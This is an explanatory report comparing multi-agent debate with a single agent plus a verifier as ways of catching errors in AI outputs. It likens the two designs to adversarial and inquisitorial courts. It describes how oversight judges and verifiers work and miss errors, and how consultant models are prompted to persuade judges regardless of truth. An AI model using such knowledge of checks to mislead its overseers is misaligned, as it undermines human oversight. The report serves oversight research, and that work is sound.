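# Multi-agent debate and single-agent orchestration with a verifier: which better catches errors in AI outputs

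## The two designs and how caught errors are counted

Large language models make mistakes that read as fluently as their correct statements, so their output needs checking. People are slow at this, and on long or technical work they may know less than the model does. Developers therefore often have models do the checking, commonly in one of two designs. In multi-agent debate, two or more model instances exchange arguments about an answer before it is final. In single-agent orchestration with a verifier, one agent (a model that plans and carries out a task in steps, often with tools such as a search engine) does the work, and a separate checking step accepts the result or sends it back. Writers often liken debate to an adversarial trial and the verifier design to an inquisitorial one.

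### One wrong deadline, two designs

Suppose a model summarizes a supply contract. Clause 9 requires a party that does not want to renew to give notice at least 60 days before the term ends. The summary gives the notice period as 30 days but is otherwise correct. Researchers build tests by planting similar errors, so they know the right verdict in advance. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), for example, uses contracts with planted discrepancies to test whether a model can detect a contradiction, locate it and explain why it is one.

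The debate design goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and his co-authors meant it as a way to train agents, which could then answer questions without debating. Many later experiments use the debate itself to check answers.

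In competitive debate, the experimenter assigns one debater to argue that the summary is accurate and the other to argue that it contains an error. Both have the contract and the summary. A competent second debater will quote clause 9. The first must still defend the summary, perhaps by pointing out that the contract mentions 30 days, although it does so in a clause on disputed invoices. The judge, meaning the person or model that decides after reading others' arguments, then rules.

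Studies vary widely in how much the judge sees. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges saw only the arguments and short excerpts marked as verbatim, never the full source text. *BLUEmed* (2026), a system that looks for errors in clinical notes, also hides the original note from its judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the judge gets the full task and the full response along with the transcript. A judge who cannot open the contract depends on the second debater to find clause 9, whereas one who can may notice the 60 days unaided, in which case the debate contributed little to catching the error.

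In consensus-seeking debate, agents try to agree on a verdict, with no assigned sides and usually no judge. For example, three agents each read the contract and the summary and report whether they found an error. Each then reads the others' verdicts and reasons and keeps or changes its own verdict. The prompts in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ask for this, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100. The rounds continue until the agents agree or reach a limit. If only one agent noticed the deadline, the outcome depends on which agents change their verdicts.

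Chen and colleagues propose collaborative debate. Two agents first give separate verdicts, and if these match, the procedure stops, so a deadline that both agents overlook is never debated. If the verdicts differ, each agent defends its own, but is instructed to quote evidence, adopt the other's correct points and name a weakness in its own argument. A judge then reads the exchange and decides. The agent that had approved the summary should concede once it reads clause 9. However, the researchers only prompted the models to debate this way and did not train them to do so.

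In the verifier design, an orchestrating agent reads the same contract, then plans and writes the summary. It may call tools or hand out subtasks. The verifier, which can be a model, a program or both, then receives the summary, the contract and usually a list of requirements, such as matching every date and sum to the clause it comes from. A program that only searched the contract for the figure 30 would find it in the invoice clause and pass the summary, so here the verifier has to read the sentence around the number. If it does, it rejects the summary and gives the reason, the agent corrects the deadline, and the verifier checks again. The verifier decides what passes without defending a side or hearing arguments that the summary is fine.

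*Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a code recipe from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows the simplest form of orchestration with a verifier. One model call writes, another evaluates the output and gives feedback, and the two repeat in a loop. In March 2026 an Anthropic engineer described a larger version for building web applications. A planner wrote the specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and failed any piece of work that fell below a set threshold on any criterion.

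That engineer calls the arrangement multi-agent, which is correct under the formal definitions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a system with one agent single-agent and a system with more than one multi-agent. It calls a multi-agent system "centralized" if an orchestrator communicates with several subordinate agents. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) uses "single-agent" only for one control loop run by one model instance, which may use tools and reflect on its own work. By either definition, adding a second model agent as verifier makes the system multi-agent. A paper reporting that single agents beat multi-agent systems may therefore have tested a single agent with no separate verifier, in which case its result is only indirect evidence about the design described here.

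Papers also use role names inconsistently. A critic is usually a model asked only to find faults in another model's output, without deciding anything. But the "critic" in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) must also write an improved answer, which is its only output. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, one of the four debating agents is called a "verifier".

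### Consultancy, the usual baseline for debate

Many debate experiments include no verifier and instead compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge hears from a single consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. The judge may question the consultant over several rounds.

In the contract example, half of all consultants would therefore have to argue that the summary is accurate after reading clause 9, and they would quote something other than that clause. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) prints a similar prompt, which tells the consultant that the correctness of its answer does not matter and that its sole goal is to convince the judge. A consultant is thus a one-sided advocate, whereas a neutral verifier that found the 60 days would have no reason to leave them out.

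Michael and colleagues chose this baseline to represent a worst case of the common training method in which people rate a model's answers. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, so they reward plausibility. Their human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. The ten-point difference measures what an opponent adds when the alternative is an adviser who must mislead in half the cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that consultancy is likely a weak baseline for this reason. They also had the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate's advantage over the unaided judge was small or absent.

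*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in the consultancy baseline. The difference is that an ordinary assistant picks the answer it argues for. Kenton and colleagues also tested that variant, which they called open consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds "double consultancy", where the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer. The only difference from debate is that there is no rebuttal, so a win over double consultancy is better evidence for the value of rebuttal than a win over a lone consultant. None of these variants tests a verifier.

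### Counting misses and false alarms

A single summary number cannot show how good a check is. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a check of either design flags 24 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 16 (caught) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Correct outputs | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A miss is a wrong output that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that it rejects. Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. For someone who uses the accepted outputs, perhaps the most useful figure is the share of them that are still wrong, here 4 of 76, or 5.3%.

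Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88% here, only 8 points above the 80% that a check would score by accepting every output and catching no errors.

Researchers often want one number that combines precision and recall. The F2 score does this while giving recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The F2 score for the example is about 0.77. In counts, it is 5 × 16 / (5 × 16 + 4 × 4 + 8), so each miss weighs four times as much as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues report F2 because, they argue, finding all the errors matters most in error detection.

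Both F2 and precision depend heavily on how common errors are in the test set. In the data that Chen and colleagues use, about 62% of GPT-4's responses contain an error. A check that flagged every response would reach an F2 of roughly 0.89, higher than the best average for any debate in their main comparison, 0.863. The debates can still be useful, because flagging everything gives the user no information, but an F2 score from a test set with this many errors should be reported alongside precision.

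When errors are rare, by contrast, most flags can be false alarms. With the same 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate, but only 2% of outputs wrong, the check catches 16 errors among 1,000 outputs and raises 98 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven is justified. At the same 2% error rate, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, gives about one justified flag in six for the most precise model verifier and one in 35 or worse for some open-weight models.

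The term "false positive" means different things in different studies. In HALLMARK it means a sound citation that the verifier flagged, which is a false alarm. In *VeRA* (2026), which had models judge 195 candidate answers to mathematical problems, "positive" means a correct answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepted, which is a miss. Precision and recall change meaning too. *VeRA* reports a recall of about 64% for debate, which is the share of correct answers that debate accepted. Of the 195 answers, 137 were wrong, and debate accepted 3 of those per run on average, so its recall of errors was 98%, against 82% for a single judge. Debate rejected 21 of the 58 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 36%, and the single judge rejected about 48%. From here on, this report uses only "miss" and "false alarm", as defined in the table.

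### Finding an error and producing a better answer

Detecting an error is different from producing a correct answer. A verifier may notice that the deadline in a summary is wrong and still propose 90 days when the correct figure is 60. Three agents could also each write a new summary, and if two of them put 60 days, the final version would be right even though no agent had found the error in the original. Many debate experiments measure only the accuracy of the final answer.

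*Detection Without Correction* (2026) measured detection and correction separately in pipelines where one model receives another's answer. Across four model families and four benchmarks, when the receiving model decided not to trust the answer, its replacement was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) adds a step in between, locating the error, and found that skill at one step poorly predicts skill at another. A Claude model recognized only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 recognized 82%, yet both corrected their errors more often than a DeepSeek model did. A model that can solve a problem may also fail to find the error in someone else's attempt. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble identifying the mistake in a student's solution even when they were also given the correct solution.

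The way an experiment is set up can rule out error detection. In the debate arm of *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the judge is prompted to select the better of two answers, or the closer one if both are wrong, so it cannot reject both. The experiment can show which procedure gives more right answers, but its results can't be used to count misses or false alarms.

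Majority voting, also called self-consistency, improves answer accuracy with less computation than debate. It draws several independent answers from a model and takes the most frequent. *ART* (2026) credits the method to Wang and colleagues in 2022. It can also be used for checking. For example, a system can ask one model five times whether the summary contains an error, and flag the summary if at least three replies say yes. The model produces each reply without seeing the others, so any gain comes from repetition alone.

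That is why budgets matter. A matched-budget comparison allows both designs the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), samples or dollars. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats equal computation as a necessary principle of evaluation and asks researchers to report the overhead of coordination as well. VeRA's comparison does not meet this standard, as the paper acknowledges, because debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one. The Anthropic engineer's test does not meet it either. The planner, generator and evaluator together produced a working game, while a lone agent produced a broken one, but the three-part system cost more than 20 times as much.

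## How the designs correspond to court procedures

The comparison with courts depends on who does which job. The jobs in any trial are framing the issue, gathering the evidence, questioning the witnesses and deciding the case. In an adversarial procedure, the parties do the first three through their lawyers, and a largely passive judge or a jury decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge directs the search for evidence, questions the witnesses and decides, while the lawyers mostly react.

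Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025), a short introduction to the adversarial and inquisitorial systems, quotes the English judge Lord Denning on the adversarial one. In a 1957 ruling, he described the advocates putting weights into the scales one after the other, with the judge deciding only at the end which way the balance tilts. An inquisitorial judge also looks for evidence and typically decides which issues are central to the case, after discussing them with the parties.

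Real courts mix the two. Cavallini and Cirillo, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, argue that the usual picture of Continental courts is wrong for civil cases. Under Italian and German law, only the parties can allege facts in a civil case, and the judge's few powers to order evidence apply only to facts a party has already raised. The judge then chooses which of the proposed witnesses to hear and examines them. Continental lawyers are strongly discouraged from preparing witnesses, whereas American lawyers prepare their own and cross-examine the other side's. Continental judges have much more room to investigate in criminal cases.

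Courts also mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. American civil judges now do much of their work managing cases before trial, and 95% to 97% of those cases end without a trial. Federal sentencing uses an inquisitorial method in which an official collects information and gives the judge a report before the hearing. French criminal procedure starts with inquisitorial methods and later moves to cross-examination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, conclude from the legal literature that no pure system of either kind exists.

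### The roles side by side

| Job | Adversarial procedure | Competitive debate | Inquisitorial procedure | Agent with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames the issue | The parties | Usually the experimenter, who assigns the answers | The judge, with the parties (in civil cases, mainly the parties) | Whoever writes the list of requirements |
| Gathers evidence | The parties' lawyers | The debaters | The judge | The verifier, if it has sources or tools |
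| Questions witnesses | The lawyers | The debaters, by rebutting each other | The judge | The verifier, if it can question the agent |
| Decides | A judge or jury | A person or a judge model | The judge | The verifier |

On this reading, the debaters are the parties and the judge model is a passive court. The verifier is an investigating magistrate, an official who gathers evidence without representing either side. In the supply contract example, a debater quoting clause 9 acts like a lawyer, and a verifier searching the contract for the notice period acts like a magistrate.

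The debate half of the table describes systems that researchers have built with courts in mind. *L-MAD* (2026), which tests debate on questions about the Japanese Civil Code, prompts one model to act as an attorney whose "sole objective" is to prove that a premise legally entails a hypothesis. A second model must prove that it does not, and a third gives the verdict as presiding judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses an adjudicator that is more passive than a human judge. It may not argue, hold a belief of its own or see the debaters' personas, so that its verdicts depend on the arguments and not on who made them.

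Other judges in debate experiments are less passive. The human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could question the debaters, demand a response on a particular point and choose when to stop, much as an American judge manages a case before trial. The *L-MAD* judge must check the lawyers' use of statutes against the Civil Code. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), the prosecutor and defense attorney present evidence in turn, and the judge model may also question the defendant.

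The comparison with a trial applies only to competitive debate. Consensus-seeking debate has no parties and usually no judge, so it is closer to jury deliberation. In collaborative debate, each side is expected to concede correct points, which a lawyer would rarely do at a client's expense.

The framing of a task limits which errors either design can find. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, each agent picked its own answer, as a litigant picks a claim. Michael and colleagues instead assigned the answers to guarantee that one debater defended the correct one. If the assigned question is whether the notice period is right, a wrong party name elsewhere in the summary may never come up. A verifier may also miss the name if its list of requirements covers only dates and sums. A Continental civil judge who is not allowed to raise a fact that both parties left out is similarly limited.

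### Who else draws the comparison

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) names law among the fields that researchers should draw on when they study people as judges of debates. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (2024) casts models as advocates, judges and juries to evaluate other models' answers. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) makes a more general comparison with human institutions, which do not assume that every individual is reliable. It argues that software can enforce restrictions that human organizations only write down as policy.

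Papers that use the word "inquisitorial" are mostly about something other than error checking. Wang and colleagues interviewed five moderators and seven users to study how Discord communities handle reports of harassment. They found that moderators mostly lead the collection of evidence, as an inquisitorial judge does, and they propose giving users more control to support privacy and fair procedure. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, want AI companies to set up internal courts of perhaps five to seven full-time staff. The staff would take an inquisitorial role, because formal litigation is burdensome, but they would use it to settle what a company's vague rules for its model mean. *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (2026) trains an agent to question lawyers the way Supreme Court justices do. The agent controls the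 questioning, but its job isn't to accept or reject another model's work.

No published text appears to link the inquisitorial model explicitly to a single agent with a verifier. Michael and colleagues come closest when they discuss what an AI magistrate would need, but they do not describe an agent with a separate checking step. The table's verifier column is therefore an interpretation, and it needs testing more than the debate column does.

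### Does the verifier investigate anything?

A magistrate gathers evidence, but a verifier that receives only the summary cannot. It can check only whether the text is plausible and consistent with itself, and "30 days" passes both checks. A verifier becomes more like a magistrate when it opens the contract, runs a program's tests, searches for a cited article or, like the evaluator that the Anthropic engineer described, clicks through the finished application. Two systems that are both said to have a "verifier" may differ in whether it gathers evidence.

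One early system falls in between. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one model, the examiner, questions another about a claim it has made. The examiner sends a first set of questions, reads the answers and asks follow-ups, within a limit of five turns. It then rules the claim correct or incorrect. In the paper's example, a model claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

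Cohen and colleagues measured error detection directly. Across several sets of factual questions, the examiner flagged over 70% of the false claims, with a precision above 80%. They compared it with simpler baselines, not with debate. They named the method after cross-examination, but a cross-examining lawyer does not decide the case. The examiner both asks the questions and rules on the claim, as an inquisitorial judge does. Its neutrality varied with the prompt, since they asked ChatGPT to verify the claim but let GPT-3 ask any question "in order to prove that the claim is wrong", which is closer to a prosecutor's role.

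The examiner also had no outside evidence. The method relies on false claims contradicting the model's other statements, so it would miss errors that are consistent. An agent that had misread the contract could answer "30 days" to every question about notice, and only someone who checked clause 9 would find the mistake.

The magistrate comparison also leaves out the parties. According to Cavallini and Cirillo, a Continental civil judge who introduces evidence on the court's own initiative must show it to the parties and let them respond. The basic verifier loop has no such step. Suppose the summary had correctly said 60 days, but the verifier rejected it because it mistook the figure in the invoice clause for the notice period. Nobody would defend the summary, and the agent might well change the correct 60 days to 30.

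### Copies of one model, with nothing at stake

Opposing lawyers in court are different people, and the better one may win regardless of the facts. Michael and colleagues suggest that AI debate can avoid this by using the same model on both sides, which evens out skill and access to information. But sharing a model also removes most of the debaters' independence. If the model tends to misread certain kinds of clauses, both debaters are likely to misread them. Assigning sides helps a little, because a debater told to find an error will at least look for one.

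The judge may share the blind spot too. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which studies questions on which people disagree, uses three instances of one model, two as debaters and one as judge, whereas no court would let one person argue both sides and then rule. The verifier design can have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues note that their examiner and the model it examines can be one model with two different prompts.

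A litigant who loses a case loses money or liberty, but a model that a researcher has only prompted to win, like the attorney in *L-MAD*, gains nothing by winning and loses nothing by giving in. According to *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, debaters without a separate evaluator typically agree too early instead of testing each other. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, intended debate as a training method, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained its debaters to win. The word "adversarial" describes an incentive only in systems trained this way, whereas in a prompted debate it describes a role the model is told to play. Results from one kind of system may therefore not apply to the other.

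### The argument against a neutral AI magistrate

Michael and colleagues address the objection that adversarial trials may seem an odd model for AI oversight, given their well-known faults. Besides unequal lawyers, they list the complaints that American prosecutors have more money and better access to forensic laboratories than the defense, that lawyers hide evidence to ambush their opponents, that trials are so long and costly that defendants accept plea bargains against their interests, and that advocates distort the facts. They say that an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate interested only in the truth develops the evidence, does not have these features. This is a fair description of the ideal, though perhaps not of any particular court.

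They still prefer debate for AI because of how models are trained. For a model to work as a neutral magistrate, someone would have to reward it directly for seeking the truth, and how to do that is the problem debate was supposed to solve. Training on human ratings can reward plausibility instead, which would produce a magistrate that only sounds neutral and correct. Debate is meant to work without an honest participant, because each debater is rewarded for winning and one way to win is to expose the other's mistakes.

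The argument counts against the common shortcut of writing "be impartial" into the verifier's prompt and doing nothing else to make it impartial. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much such wording can matter. Removing instructions to be skeptical from the prompt of a judge model with 35 billion parameters raised its score by about 0.08 when it heard a single consultant, but by only 0.014 when it heard a full debate. (The score is macro-F1, a balanced combination of precision and recall averaged over right and wrong answers.) With a judge of 122 billion parameters, the change made almost no difference in either format. The experiment included no verifier, but a verifier usually reads one side's work with no opponent present, so a small one may be just as sensitive to its instructions.

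A good reply to the argument is that rewarding truth doesn't require an opponent when the truth is already known. A developer can plant errors in contract summaries and base the verifier's training reward on its misses and false alarms. Cohen and colleagues could score their examiner because they used questions with known answers, and they checked the claims marked as incorrect by hand to fix labeling mistakes. A developer can therefore reward a verifier, acting as magistrate, for being right about contracts, code with tests, arithmetic and citations.

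Michael and colleagues rely on known answers too. Their plan for future debate systems includes an AI judge, which developers might train to predict either the correct answers or the confidence of human judges. They worry that a judge trained on correct answers might learn to answer from memory and ignore the arguments, so that debating in front of it would teach the debaters very little. Once a model replaces the human judge, debate and the verifier may both start from the same labeled cases.

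This reply does not apply where there are no labeled cases. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests debate on code and logic for this reason. The researchers' long-term interest is in research proposals, experimental plans and long agent tasks, but they could not tell whether their own labels in those areas were right. A verifier trained on planted contract errors might also catch errors in a research proposal, or it might have learned only what planted errors look like, and nobody could find out by scoring it on proposals without reliable labels. Michael and colleagues likewise consider the reliability of AI judges an open problem on very hard questions and in fields without known answers.

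Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that people can do themselves, tasks where they can only recognize a good result, and tasks where the result may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice until someone points it out. Debate was designed for the last kind. These tasks have no answer key, but a debate with a human judge still produces a winner, and that outcome can be used for training. Whether the winner is right depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate would amplify a strong judge's abilities and a weak judge's biases, although it offers this only as an intuition, and it was written with human judges in mind. A weak model may be a worse judge than a human, if the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds up.

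## What studies of court procedure found

Researchers have compared the two court procedures since the early 1970s, economists mostly with mathematical models and psychologists with mock cases. Their measures differ, and economists usually judge a procedure by the sum of what Zywicki, in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, calls error costs and administrative costs. Error costs are the harm done by wrong decisions, and administrative costs are the expense of reaching any decision. A procedure that lets more errors through can therefore still rate better in the economists' studies if its administrative costs are low enough.

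### What a court can learn from silence

The best-known theoretical result in favor of the adversarial procedure is in Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996; journal version 1998). Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who decides based on the reports of two self-interested parties. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. Shin attributes this to increasing returns from the parties' information. Each improvement in a party's information adds more to the quality of the decision than the one before, which isn't true of the investigating arbitrator's information.

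An example much simpler than Shin's model shows where such returns can come from. Two parties dispute a claim, and each is in the right half the time. When in the right, party A can prove it in 90% of cases and party B in only 30%. Neither can forge proof, but each can withhold proof that helps the other. An investigating arbitrator of average ability finds the truth in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, and so decides correctly 80% of the time.

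If the arbitrator listens to the parties instead, a party that produces proof wins. If neither does, the arbitrator should rule for B, because A would probably have had proof if it had been in the right. The arbitrator is then wrong only when A was in the right but had no proof. That happens in 10% of half the cases, or 5% overall, so the arbitrator is right 95% of the time.

If both parties could prove their case 60% of the time, the two procedures would each be accurate 80% of the time. If party A could instead prove its case 90% of the time and party B 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the accuracy of the adversarial procedure would rise to 95%. Under that procedure, better information for the weaker party improves accuracy only once that party overtakes the other. With an investigating arbitrator, each point of improvement raises accuracy by the same amount, whichever party it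 goes to.

All of this depends on how the arbitrator treats silence. An arbitrator who tossed a coin whenever neither party had proof would be right 80% of the time, no more often than the investigator. The arbitrator also has to know which party is better informed.

### Private and correlated information

Experiments can test whether people draw such inferences. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, ran a series of mock disputes over several years. In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the decision, while in the inquisitorial version the referee led the fact-finding and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The experimenters knew who ought to win, so they could record whether the hidden fact came out and whether the referee decided correctly.

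The party who should have lost, whom they called Mr. Wrong, held a fact that discredited his own case. In the private-information condition, his opponent, Mr. Right, knew nothing about it. Here the inquisitorial procedure did better, both at bringing out the fact and at reaching the correct decision. In the correlated-information condition, Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, and the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. ("Correlated" refers here to overlapping knowledge, which helps a check. Correlated errors, where two models make the same mistakes, hurt it.)

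A likely explanation is that an opponent with a clue knows what to ask and is eager to ask it. Without the clue, wanting to win doesn't help him find the right question, and a referee who can question both parties freely may be more likely to find it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

These results are awkward for Shin's theory. In the private condition one party is much better informed than the other, the situation in which the example above gives the adversarial procedure its largest advantage. That advantage required a decider who could draw the right inference from a party's silence, and Block and Parker (2000) tested this directly in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*. In disputes where the decisive fact never came out, they found that deciders did not reason as Shin had assumed. Adversarial deciders were also more inclined to split the amount at stake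 equally. In the version published in 2004, inquisitorial deciders were more accurate in these disputes, the opposite of what Shin's theory implies.

Shin's theorem can still be correct about an ideal arbitrator, but it is a poor guide to someone who treats missing evidence as no information. The people in these experiments seem to have been closer to the second kind of decider.

### The strongest evidence or the average

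*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares the two procedures as statistical methods. In its model, the adversarial court has the advantage of better-informed parties, and the inquisitorial court has the advantage of neutrality. The adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favorable pieces of evidence that the two parties produce, while the inquisitorial court uses the mean of a sample. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better.

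A small calculation shows how that can happen. Ten pieces of evidence each suggest an amount of damages, drawn from a range centered on the correct amount. In the adversarial court, the plaintiff shows only the highest of the ten and the defendant only the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint of the two. The inquisitorial court averages all ten. Variance measures how widely each court's estimate scatters around the correct amount, so lower is better.

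| How the evidence is spread | Variance of the midpoint | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 1/264, or 0.0038 | 1/120, or 0.0083 |
| Bell-shaped (normal), with variance 1 | about 0.19 | 0.10 |

When evidence is uniformly distributed, an adversarial court that sees only the highest and lowest of ten items estimates the center more accurately than an inquisitorial court that sees all ten. The two extremes usually fall close to the ends of the range, so their midpoint is close to its center. For n items on a range of width 1, the midpoint's variance is 1/(2(n+1)(n+2)) and the mean's is 1/(12n), so the midpoint's relative advantage grows as evidence accumulates. The inquisitorial court is more accurate when evidence follows a bell curve, because the range then has no fixed ends and one extreme value shifts the midpoint by half its distance from the rest but shifts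 the mean of ten items by only a tenth.

The midpoint stands in for Kobayashi and Froeb's estimator, which uses a difference. Suppose the court scores each party's best item by how strongly it favors that party, counting from a neutral zero. A lowest value below zero then becomes a positive score for the defendant. Subtracting that score from the plaintiff's gives the highest value plus the lowest, which is twice the midpoint, so on this reading the two estimators carry the same information. Simply subtracting the lowest value from the highest would show how far apart the parties are, but not who is closer to the truth. Kobayashi and Froeb's model also includes the cost of producing evidence, which the table omits.

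Skewed evidence causes a different problem by making the midpoint wrong on average. For example, if values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are small and a few are large, the lowest of ten draws averages 0.1 and the highest about 2.9. The midpoint between them averages about 1.5, which is 50% above the true mean and favors the party with the extreme evidence.

*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model, each party constructs an interpretation of the evidence, and a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. The resulting decisions favor the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias disappears as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits it.

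### How hard lawyers search, and what they pass on

These models take the evidence as given or assume how the parties behave. A common argument for the adversarial procedure is that partisan lawyers find more evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in a case about a tavern stabbing where the only issue was self-defense. The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

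The experimenters told half the students to serve a client and made their pay depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, with no pay tied to the verdict. They also varied the strength of each student's case by making 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favorable.

Partisans searched harder only when most of the facts were against their side. When 25% of the facts favored them, they bought about 26 facts on average, while the students who served the court bought about 20. When 50% or 75% of the facts were favorable, the difference was not statistically significant.

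Lind and his co-authors scored the selection of facts each student passed on from 0, for the same mix as the student had found, towards 1, for a selection heavily tilted to the student's own side. Group averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for the partisans and from 0.01 to 0.15 for the court's helpers. Partisans who faced another partisan shared slightly more unfavorable facts, but they still withheld nearly all of them.

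Together, the two results give a rough idea of what the judge hears. In a lopsided case with a partisan lawyer on each side, the weaker side's lawyer bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favorable, and the stronger side's lawyer bought 17, about 13 of them favorable. If each lawyer told the judge every favorable fact and nothing else, 35% of what the judge heard would support the weaker side, when the true share was 25%. The extra searching would therefore make a bad case look better than it was. But the judge would also be less likely to miss a fact that helped the weaker side, and in some cases one such fact decides the outcome.

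In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and Lind published an experiment on deciders who came to a case with a bias. Having two opposing people present the case reduced the effect of that bias more than having one person present it. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that Thibaut and Walker concluded from their experiments that the adversarial procedure is better at establishing facts and combating bias. Their subjects also always preferred it, whichever system their home country used, but a preference doesn't show that a procedure catches more errors.

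These experiments tested a weak form of inquisitorial procedure. They used one neutral presenter, or two lawyers trying to be helpful, rather than a judge who decides what to look for and keeps asking questions. Block and colleagues gave the referee that power in their mock disputes, and their results were much less one-sided. Their study is better evidence for comparing debate with a verifier that can investigate.

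### What it costs to persuade

Partisans also spend money on persuasion, and some of that spending produces only distortion. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models a plaintiff and a defendant who both know the true amount of damages. The arbitrator knows only how such amounts are usually distributed, and each testimony costs a fixed fee.

In the simplest version, nobody can lie. Under the adversarial procedure, the plaintiff testifies if the true amount is above the average by at least the fee, and the defendant testifies if it is below the average by at least the fee. If the difference is smaller than the fee, neither testifies and the arbitrator awards the average. They never both testify, because one truthful testimony settles the amount. An inquisitorial arbitrator must decide whether to order testimony before knowing anything about the particular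 case, so the arbitrator orders it in every such case or in none.

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. The average is $100,000, the standard deviation is $20,000 and the fee is $10,000. The distribution is bell-shaped, and the social cost grows with the square of the error. The parties to an adversarial case then stay silent 38% of the time. The adversarial procedure has the lower total cost if society puts the cost of a $10,000 error between about $1,600 and $31,000. Below that range it is better to hear nobody, and above it, it is better to order testimony every time. Only the inquisitorial arbitrator can do either.

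In the fuller version, the parties can exaggerate, but bigger exaggerations cost them more, just as an expert witness might charge more for a bolder distortion. The arbitrator expects this and corrects for it, so testimony still reveals the true amount when that amount is far enough from the average. The money spent on exaggerating is wasted. Each party exaggerates less if both testify, because the arbitrator gives each testimony less weight, and an inquisitorial arbitrator can insist on hearing both. If exaggeration is expensive and the fixed fee is low, the inquisitorial procedure is better no matter how much society values accuracy. The correction requires the arbitrator to know exactly how far each party will exaggerate, which would be hard for a person or a model.

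Gordon Tullock, the economist whose work Zywicki reviews, thought that adversarial litigation generally wastes resources because each side spends to cancel out the other's spending. Parisi (2000), in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation*, treated the choice of procedure as a sliding scale, from cases where the outcome depends on the parties' efforts to cases where it depends on the judge's own findings.

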